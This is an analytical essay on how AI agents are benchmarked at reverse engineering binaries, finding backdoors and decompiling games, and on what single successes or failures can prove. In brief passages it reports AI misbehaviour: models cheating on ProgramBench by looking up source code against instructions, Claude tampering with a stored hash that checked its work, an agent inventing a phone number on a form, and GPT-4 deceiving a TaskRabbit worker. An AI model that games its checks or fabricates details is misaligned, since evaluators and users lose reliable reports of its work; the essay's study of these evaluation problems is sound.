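Mythos 5.1 still understood a good deal of the games and malware. It completed 76% of all the individual tasks in the benchmark, so even if it completed every task on protocols, file formats and firmware, it must have completed at least about half of the others. Its score on games and malware is close to zero because a program counts as solved only if all six tasks succeed. Vals AI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show the same pattern in the public test, where its best runs on the game found five of the six hidden behaviours.

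Misunderstanding the malware grading probably wasn't Mythos 5.1's main problem. Adding a sentence to the prompt to explain the grading raised the model's overall score by only 0.6 points, compared with 5.8 for Opus 5.5.

Feedback may explain part of the difference, since agents can check their progress much more easily on the compressor and the simulated chip than on the game. The scores fit this explanation, but the five designs also differ in many other ways, so we can't conclude from them that feedback is the cause.

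Success on one kind of program is a better guide to which of two models is stronger. Seven models in the public test have results for both protocols and games, and they rank in the same order on both, except that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-5.5 swap places. But the ranking on the easier kind stops being informative once most models can solve it. All five models in the table solved about 90% or more of the protocols, and the one that solved the most did worst on games.

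### From source code to binaries

Many security benchmarks give the agent a program's source code, so it matters whether success on them carries over to binaries. Spence and colleagues examined a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used and found that 46.5% were in software from vendors that don't release source code.

Spence and colleagues argue that success with source code doesn't necessarily predict success with other kinds of program. They cite GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, which are strong at source-code security but fully solved only 31.5% and 26.9% of their graded instances in the public test. Both figures understate the models' abilities, since the models scored higher without safeguards.

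Fable's score also partly measures other models. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) explains that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 handled the requests that Fable refused. They helped on 195 of the 262 instances. If those count as failures, Fable's score falls from 22.9% (60 solved) to 10.7% (28 solved). Fable solved 42% of the 67 instances it handled alone, but these may not be typical of the rest.

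More basically, percentages from different tests aren't comparable. A model that scores 80% on one test and 30% on another may lack a skill that the second test needs, or the second test may just be harder. A more useful question is whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra include results on ExploitGym, in which agents must turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. Spence and colleagues class it as a source-code benchmark.

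| Model | ExploitGym | SRE-Bench, public test, share of graded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 82.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 12.5% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, except for Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are almost tied on ExploitGym. They are also close on SRE-Bench without safeguards, where Mythos 5.1 stands in for Fable. In this small group, models that are better with source code are also better with binaries.

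GPT-6 Astra weakens the claim further, because it leads on both. It doesn't refute the claim, since "not necessarily" allows for a model that is good at both, and training on binaries could have produced its success on them without skill at source code. The ExploitGym scores also don't predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would solve 94% of protocols but only 12.5% of games. Spence and colleagues are right that binaries need their own tests. Measuring how much the missing source matters would require setting the same tasks on the same programs twice, once with the source and once without.

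### One program, several goals

Even on a single binary, an agent can reach one goal and miss another. In CREBench, Chen and colleagues set four 25-point tasks for each encryption program: name the cipher, extract the key, rewrite the encryption in Python, and recover the secret input that the program accepts. GPT-5.4 did best of the eight models tested in spring 2026. On its best of three attempts at each program, it averaged 64 points and recovered the secret input 59% of the time. Weaker models earned some points for naming the cipher and finding the key, but far fewer for the other two tasks.

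Success at rewriting the encryption and success at recovering the secret were closely related, with a correlation of 0.8, where 1 means they always succeed or fail together and 0 means they are unrelated. According to the logs, the correlation wasn't higher because some agents rewrote only the core cipher, which was enough to decrypt the secret but left out other things the program did to its input. Others recovered the secret and never went back to fix mistakes in their code. Recovering the secret is therefore imperfect evidence that an agent can explain the program.

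Three human experts averaged 92 points on 48 of the 432 challenges, all at the hardest of three difficulty levels, with up to two hours for each. GPT-5.4's 64 points include the easier levels, so the 28-point gap probably understates the experts' lead. On the hardest combination of settings, GPT-5.4 averaged 33 points in a single attempt. Running it in Codex instead of Chen and colleagues' own harness raised this to 45, so part of the gap came from the software around the model.

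The agents also had a limit of 30 rounds of tool use per challenge. Chen and colleagues say that in early trials models rarely succeeded when allowed to go past the limits, but a newer model might. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.4, so these scores shouldn't be taken as the current gap between models and experts.

ProgramBench, created by Yang and colleagues, tests a different ability, although the company Mercor also calls it reverse engineering on its leaderboard for the benchmark. Agents have to work from a program's behaviour and documentation, and the program file's permissions block tools like Ghidra.

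Yang and colleagues tested nine models on the 200 programs in May 2026, and none passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Within a week, Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's makers, reported that GPT-5.5 had fully solved one of the programs. It did so at two reasoning settings, using C at one and Python at the other.

A model could understand much of a program and still score this low, because a single failed test counts against the whole program and half of the programs have 770 tests or more. If a rebuilt program had a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 tests, and the tests were independent, it would pass them all only 46% of the time. The scores also don't measure how well a model reads machine code, because the rules prevent it from reading any.

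The programs are also not new to the models, since all 200 are open source. Yang and colleagues tested whether models were reciting the originals by having them write in a different programming language. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, but three GPT models improved, so the experiment doesn't show how much the models relied on memory. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and instructions that forbade cheating. A panel of language models judged that three of the four had cheated on 20–36% of the programs, mostly by looking up the source code.

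The programs' difficulty was more consistent across models. Small command-line tools such as fzf, which searches lists, were easier for nearly every model than the video software FFmpeg or the PHP interpreter. Within this one type of task, if one model fails on a program, others probably will too.

These scores can also be misleading when another model does the work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, handed over to another model on every ProgramBench task. A score published under Fable 5's name would have been little evidence of its own ability.

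### Looking for something that may not be there

In all these tests, the agent knows there is an answer to find, while an analyst checking a program for hidden dangers doesn't know whether it has any. An agent asked where the shop program's discount starts can find the relevant function, try a few orders and stop. But if it is asked whether the program contains a backdoor, it can't safely answer "no" until it has considered all two thousand functions. It also has to judge what each function is for, since a command that lets the owner change prices remotely might be a feature or a backdoor.

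Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, describe BinaryAudit, a benchmark that tests how well AI agents find backdoors in compiled programs. They added backdoors to open-source network programs and compiled them. In most tasks, the agent had to say whether a binary contained a backdoor and give the address of the function that held it. The backdoors weren't sophisticated, and a skilled person could find them fairly easily. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 49%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 44%.

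One backdoor in a web server ran any command that arrived in a particular line of a web request. Claude Opus 4.5 found it in five minutes. It first searched the program's text for suspicious words, without success. It then listed the system functions that each library used and saw that one library could run shell commands. This led it to a function called `li_check_debug_header`, which it decompiled, and it confirmed that the main program called the function. The search was sensible, but the file still contained the function's original name, which Claude cited as a reason for suspicion.

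Claude Opus 4.6 failed on a more obvious backdoor in dnsmasq, a program that assigns addresses to devices on a network. It found the right function and saw that it ran a shell command. But because the public version of dnsmasq can run scripts when it assigns an address, Claude mistook the backdoor for that feature. The command came from a message that anyone on the network could send, but Claude never checked its source.

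Models also reported backdoors in clean programs 28% of the time. For example, Gemini 3 Pro described how an attacker could run commands through one of a server's settings, but the code only reads that setting as a number.

False alarms matter so much because most programs are clean. Suppose an agent checks 10,000 programs and 1 in 100 has a backdoor. It catches 49% of the backdoors, like Opus 4.6, and wrongly flags 20% of the clean programs, which is somewhat better than the 28% in BinaryAudit:

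```
with a backdoor:    100 × 0.49 =    49 flagged
clean:            9,900 × 0.20 = 1,980 flagged

share of flagged programs with a backdoor:
49 / (49 + 1,980) = 2.4%
```

An analyst would have to examine about 41 flagged programs for each real backdoor, and 51 backdoors would still go unnoticed. Even if the agent caught all 100 backdoors, only 4.8% of the programs it flagged would contain one if it still raised as many false alarms. Grabowski and colleagues say that a practical tool should raise false alarms on fewer than 0.001% of clean programs. At that rate, even an agent that missed half the backdoors would almost always be right when it flagged a program.

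The result also depends on which programs the agent gets. If an earlier filter had removed most of the clean ones, so that half of the rest had backdoors, 71% of the programs the same agent flagged would have backdoors. A tool could therefore help sort suspicious files even if it were useless for scanning everything on a company's computers. BinaryAudit's scores come from early 2026 and newer models may do much better, but their results will still depend on how common backdoors are in the programs they check.

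An agent can avoid many false alarms by demonstrating what it has found. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that give the model a security goal whose achievement can be verified. The challenges have no planted flaws or prescribed route to the goal. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the top level, Elite. GPT-6 Astra is therefore far better than its predecessor at open-ended work too, but its near-perfect results on some SRE-Bench programs don't carry over to every security task.

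Malware analysts often have no such demonstration to aim for, because they have to decide what a program was meant to do. The models that took fast16 for a rootkit misjudged its purpose when they worked alone. According to Red Sky Alliance, they were much more useful as assistants. With Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a less experienced analyst could do in 8–10 hours what had taken an expert three weeks. The time saved may be partly due to the expert's earlier work, since a program is easier to analyse once someone has worked out what it does.

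## What can a single demonstration prove?

Suppose someone posts that an agent reverse-engineered the stripped shop program and correctly reported that the discount starts at eleven items. If the account is accurate, it disproves the claim that language models can't recover a pricing rule from machine code, since one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. Researchers call such a result an existence proof.

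It establishes little else. The agent might fail on the next nine attempts, or on a payroll program of the same size, and nobody can tell from the post how it found the rule. The proof also covers only what the agent did with its tools and a person's help. If the agent used the decompiler Ghidra, for example, the result doesn't show that models can read raw machine code without one.

### The attempts nobody posts

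Imagine a model with a 1% chance of rebuilding a certain old game, and 300 people who each try once. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

```
1 − 0.99^300 = 1 − 0.049 = 95.1%
```

On average, three people will succeed. They will probably post about it, and the other 297 probably won't.

A much better model might have a 50% chance of success per attempt instead of 1%. If 300 people try it, at least one success is practically certain. But the chance was already 95% with the weaker model, so a reader who sees one successful post can hardly tell the two models apart. If one person had announced a single attempt in advance and then succeeded, that result would be 50 times as likely with the better model. The number of posts would also help, since the better model would produce about 150 successes, but only if readers knew roughly how many people had tried.

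One person can create the same effect alone by trying twenty programs and writing up the best result.

Even if no failures are hidden, we can infer little about a model's success rate from one success. A common way to set a lower limit is to exclude any rate that would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. One success in one attempt therefore excludes only rates below 5%. If all n independent attempts succeed, the lower limit is the rate p for which pⁿ = 0.05.

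| Successes, with no failures | Lower limit on the success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

These limits assume that readers would also have heard about failed attempts. In the example with 300 people, each person who succeeded could calculate a lower limit of 5%, even though the true rate is 1%.

Unreported failures can weaken an existence proof only if the check on the success is unreliable. Suppose the model can't do the task at all, but the check accepts 1% of its wrong answers. In 300 independent attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one wrong answer passes. A byte-for-byte comparison will almost never accept a wrong function by accident, so a match remains convincing however many attempts came before it. A plausible explanation that someone only skimmed is much less convincing if it was the best of many.

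### Other ways to get the same result

The agent could also have reported the right discount by remembering the shop's source code instead of working it out from the machine code. A program with a changed detail is therefore a better test than a familiar one.

The prompt might also have given away part of the answer. An agent asked to "find where the bulk discount starts" knows that there is a bulk discount. Hacker News user godelski made this point about BinaryAudit, the benchmark of hidden backdoors. Telling a model that a program may contain small backdoors directs its search, so the experimenter has to check whether success depends on that wording.

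A person can reveal more to the agent during the run. If the agent first reports that the discount starts at ten items and its user asks, "Did you check an order of exactly ten?", the question reveals where the mistake is. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) describe Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof. Its trainer was unknowingly cueing it with his breath.

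Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute write about whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, but one of their examples applies to any demonstration. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model trying to hire a worker through the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and deceiving the worker by posing as a blind person. People who repeated the story often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell what other help the model had.

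The check may also accept an answer that the agent reached by guessing. In one BinaryAudit task, the makers put a backdoor into the password-checking function of the program Dropbear. Hacker News user comex reran the task with Claude Opus 4.6 and reported that Claude said, before looking at the binary, that it would start with the password checks because backdoors are common there. The first function it examined was the right one. According to comex, the grader seemed to check only which function the agent named, so Claude could have invented any backdoor in that function and passed.

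The benchmark's results strengthen this suspicion. Claude named the right function in two of its three runs, but it also reported a backdoor in both of its runs on a clean copy of the program. When the makers put a backdoor in a different function, no agent found it. comex's run hadn't finished, and there were only five runs, so Claude may have found the real backdoor at least once. But without the clean copy, two successes out of three would have looked like good evidence.

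### Why a failure proves little

Failures are weak evidence too. By the same kind of calculation, one failed attempt excludes only success rates above 95%. Excluding rates above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, and even then the result applies only to the set-up tested.

GPT-5.6 Sol's large gain at higher reasoning settings is an extreme case, but other models improve too. Spence and colleagues give the share of SRE-Bench attempts that fully solved the program at each setting, without safeguards:

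| Reasoning setting | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | not run | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Medium | 5.8% | 72.2% | 59.9% |
| High | 16.7% | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Extra high | 41.2% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| Maximum | 55.8% | 88.0% | 82.1% |

Retrying at the medium setting wouldn't have shown what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. With four attempts per instance, the model solved 8.8% of the 262 instances at medium and 68.7% at the maximum setting. So on at least 157 instances, it failed all four attempts at medium but succeeded at least once at maximum.

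The wording of the task also matters. The extra sentence about malware grading that helped Opus 5.5 specified only what counted as a finished job and contained no information about the program. A human analyst would have asked what counted as finished.

Sometimes a model fails a task because of the harness. OpenAI's models had never solved the BinaryAudit task with a backdoor in dnsmasq. A reader called Tiberium ran it with GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenAI's own harness instead of the benchmark's, and reported on Hacker News that the model found the backdoor on the first try. That is a single success, with the limits described above. But one of the benchmark's makers then reran the model at higher reasoning settings, and it located backdoors about as well as the best models, still without any false alarms.

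Failures also go out of date. *magic-decomp*, a 2024 project by stephenjayakar, tried to automate matching decompilation for the GameCube game Super Smash Bros. Melee. A script sent assembly to a model, compiled the C code it returned, and scored the result against the original. GPT-4o's results were disappointing. o1-preview improved slightly when it could revise its answers, but it never reached a match and was too slow to be worth using. The failure covered only these two OpenAI models in one homemade harness, and the developer didn't try Claude. Later agents, with some human help, matched every function in both Snowboard Kids games. That was the same kind of work, but on games for a different console, so it wasn't a repeat of the Melee test.

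Even people who know a project well can misjudge how long a failure will last. Lewis wrote that work on Snowboard Kids 2 had stalled, "this time perhaps for good", but later finished it.

A failure is most useful to someone who has to work with the same set-up. A company that can afford only the medium setting needs the 5.8% figure. To learn about the model itself, someone has to test whether it still fails with more effort, a clearer task and a different harness. The twelve functions that never matched in gambiconf's test are closer to that kind of evidence, with up to 36 attempts each, but in some cases Claude had run out of time.

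### The dispute over anecdotes

Researchers disagree about how much weight single cases deserve. Summerfield and colleagues argue mainly by comparison with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and people took this as evidence that she could combine words into new phrases. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who hoped to show the same with his own chimp, Nim, recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. Nim's famous 16-sign sentence was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

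The researchers remembered the impressive moments but had no estimate of how often such moments would occur by chance, so their evidence could mislead without anyone faking it. Summerfield and colleagues therefore want every striking example to be reported with a count of how often the behaviour occurred, a description of the circumstances and, where possible, a control condition.

Summerfield and colleagues' argument is strongest for claims about what a system tends to do. In their example, a tennis player wrongly calls a serve out, and one bad call can't show whether the player cheats or made a mistake. But one success may be enough to show what a system can do, if luck and prompting couldn't have produced it. Washoe's "water bird" fails that test, since she might have been naming the water and then the bird. A long function that compiles to exactly the original bytes passes, provided nobody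 tampered with the check. The lesson from the apes therefore applies fully to the annotated map of Turbo Pascal, but for a matched function it applies only to how often the model succeeds. Summerfield and colleagues also accept that AI changes faster than chimpanzees do, and that researchers may sometimes have to publish before running every control.

Another objection is that a single success doesn't show which ability it measures. Nobody can measure an ability directly, as they could a person's height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such a quantity a construct, a term from social science, and describes two conditions for trusting a set of tests. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). One demonstration gives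 only one result, so nobody can check either condition. Rebuilding an old game takes some skill at reading assembly, some knowledge of how games work and a lot of ordinary programming, and nobody can tell from one finished game which of these the model was good at.

This is a serious problem for anyone who concludes that a model "can reverse-engineer software", but not for someone who claims only that the game now runs. Benchmarks can have the same problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that weak links between a benchmark's tasks and the ability it is supposed to measure lead to poorly supported claims. SRE-Bench's averages, which hide huge differences between kinds of program, are a mild example.

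Philosophers have made the opposite complaint, that people are too quick to treat a failure as evidence of inability. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and an anxious student may know the material and still fail. They argue that researchers readily accept that language models can perform well without competence, but neglect the possibility that a competent model can perform badly. A model may fail because the task also demands something irrelevant to the ability being tested, or because it had too little computation, as GPT-5.6 Sol evidently did at the medium setting.

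Lewis's brief trial of OpenAI's Codex on Snowboard Kids 2 shows how demands unrelated to reading assembly can affect a demonstration. The trial went badly, and the worst problems were with Git, the tool that saves changes to a project. But Lewis found that Codex was also poor at the decompilation, so the Git problems don't fully explain the result.

Defenders of a model can excuse any failure this way, so they should have to change the suspected cause and show that the model then succeeds, as was done in the SRE-Bench runs. Even then, people may disagree about which causes are irrelevant. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over puzzles that use a scrambled alphabet. Critics took the models' poor results as evidence that they lacked general skill at analogies, while defenders blamed the counting that the puzzles require. Similarly, if a model understands a decryption routine but gets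 its 32-bit arithmetic wrong, a teacher might forgive the error, but the recovered code still won't work.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a success because the model used a method people wouldn't use. They care whether the method is general. A model that adds new numbers correctly by an unfamiliar procedure is competent at addition, while one that only looks up memorised sums is not. By that standard, the agents that recovered Quarkslab's hidden text by emulating small pieces of code deserve credit for a method that could work elsewhere, even though they never untangled the protection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats two mistakes as equally real: seeing human abilities in a model too easily, and holding it to standards that people wouldn't meet.

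*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) offers the best defence of single cases. It recommends giving agents a few long, messy, real tasks and studying the logs closely. Its main argument is that estimating an agent's average performance takes many runs, while finding out what is possible may take only one, with a person on hand to clear away obstacles unrelated to the task. Nobody can afford hundreds of runs of a project that costs $20,000. A success that is expensive today is also an early warning, because many people may soon be able to repeat it cheaply.

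SRE-Bench supports that last step. At its medium setting, GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did at its maximum setting, with about a seventh of the output. Dismissing GPT-5.6 Sol's best results as too expensive to matter would therefore soon have proved a mistake.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the approach themselves by having an agent build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded at a cost of about $1,000, only $25 of which went on building and submitting the app. It needed help five times, but only once through its own fault, when it lost track of a credential it had already received. It also invented a phone number for Apple's form, which was visible in the logs but would not have appeared in a pass-or-fail score.

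They acknowledge that one success shows a task is feasible but is little evidence of how a typical attempt would go. They also acknowledge that such tests can't rank models, because two runs of one model may differ more than two models do, and that when people are allowed to help, it is hard to tell what the agent achieved. These concessions bring them close to Summerfield and colleagues. The two groups still differ mostly over whether it is worse to miss a new ability or to believe in one that isn't there, and the answer depends on the decision at hand. One sound success is enough to worry a company that protects its software by keeping the source secret, but not enough to justify a company replacing its analysts.

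### What a demonstration should report

Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, document human interventions, publish logs, monitor the agent as it runs, rehearse, and report costs. Almost every published case they surveyed lacked at least one important part of this. Demonstrations of reverse engineering need a few additions to these recommendations, because a model may already know the program and because wrong code can look right.

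The table applies this kind of list to *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, in which Lewis describes the unattended loop that worked through Snowboard Kids 2.

| What to report | Mistake it helps prevent | What Lewis reports |
|---|---|---|
| The exact task and the claim | Turning one result into a general ability | C code for one function at a time that compiles to the original bytes |
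| Public material about the target, and everything the agent received | Mistaking memory or hints for analysis | Prompt and tools described; no test for memory |
| Model, reasoning setting and harness | Blaming or crediting the model for its set-up | Mostly Claude Opus 4.5, in a loop described in detail; no reasoning setting |
| All human help, including preparation | Overlooking human steering | Nobody intervenes during a run; Lewis built the loop and its tools |
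| The check, and whether the agent can alter it | Accepting wrong answers | Exact match with the original game; explicit warnings against accepting a changed checksum |
| How the targets were chosen, and every attempt | Hiding failures | Easiest functions first; failures logged, but no success rate for a fixed set |
| Logs | Relying on the agent's own account | Claude's output saved to a file |
| Time and cost | Ignoring what the result took | Three weeks, with runs of over eight hours; no token count or price |

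By this standard the post is much better than most. Luck is an implausible explanation because the check is exact, although Claude later tampered with the stored hash, so someone has to protect the check. Memory is also unlikely to explain most of the matches. The project was public, but if nobody had matched a function before, there was no matching source online for Claude to remember, unless the original code had leaked.

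Lewis's own contribution to the result is harder to judge. One Hacker News reader pointed out that he had supplied good rules of thumb and a very specific goal, and that experienced reverse engineers get similar results under those conditions. Another objected to the word "one-shot", since Claude sometimes made dozens of attempts at one function. Lewis uses the word to mean that Claude follows a single prompt and exits without further help. That describes the run fairly but leaves out the months of preparation behind it.

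The biggest gap in the demonstration is the lack of a reliable success rate. Lewis estimated that Opus 4.5 could match roughly 79% of the game's functions, but the loop had taken the easiest ones first, so its early success rate was bound to be higher than its rate across the whole game. gambiconf noticed that Lewis had no results for a fixed set of functions and ran the 60-function test to get some. The test used two other games because Snowboard Kids 2 by then had too few easy functions left for a balanced sample. Lewis could have got a comparable figure at the start by setting aside 60 functions at random, running the loop on each, and publishing how many it matched.
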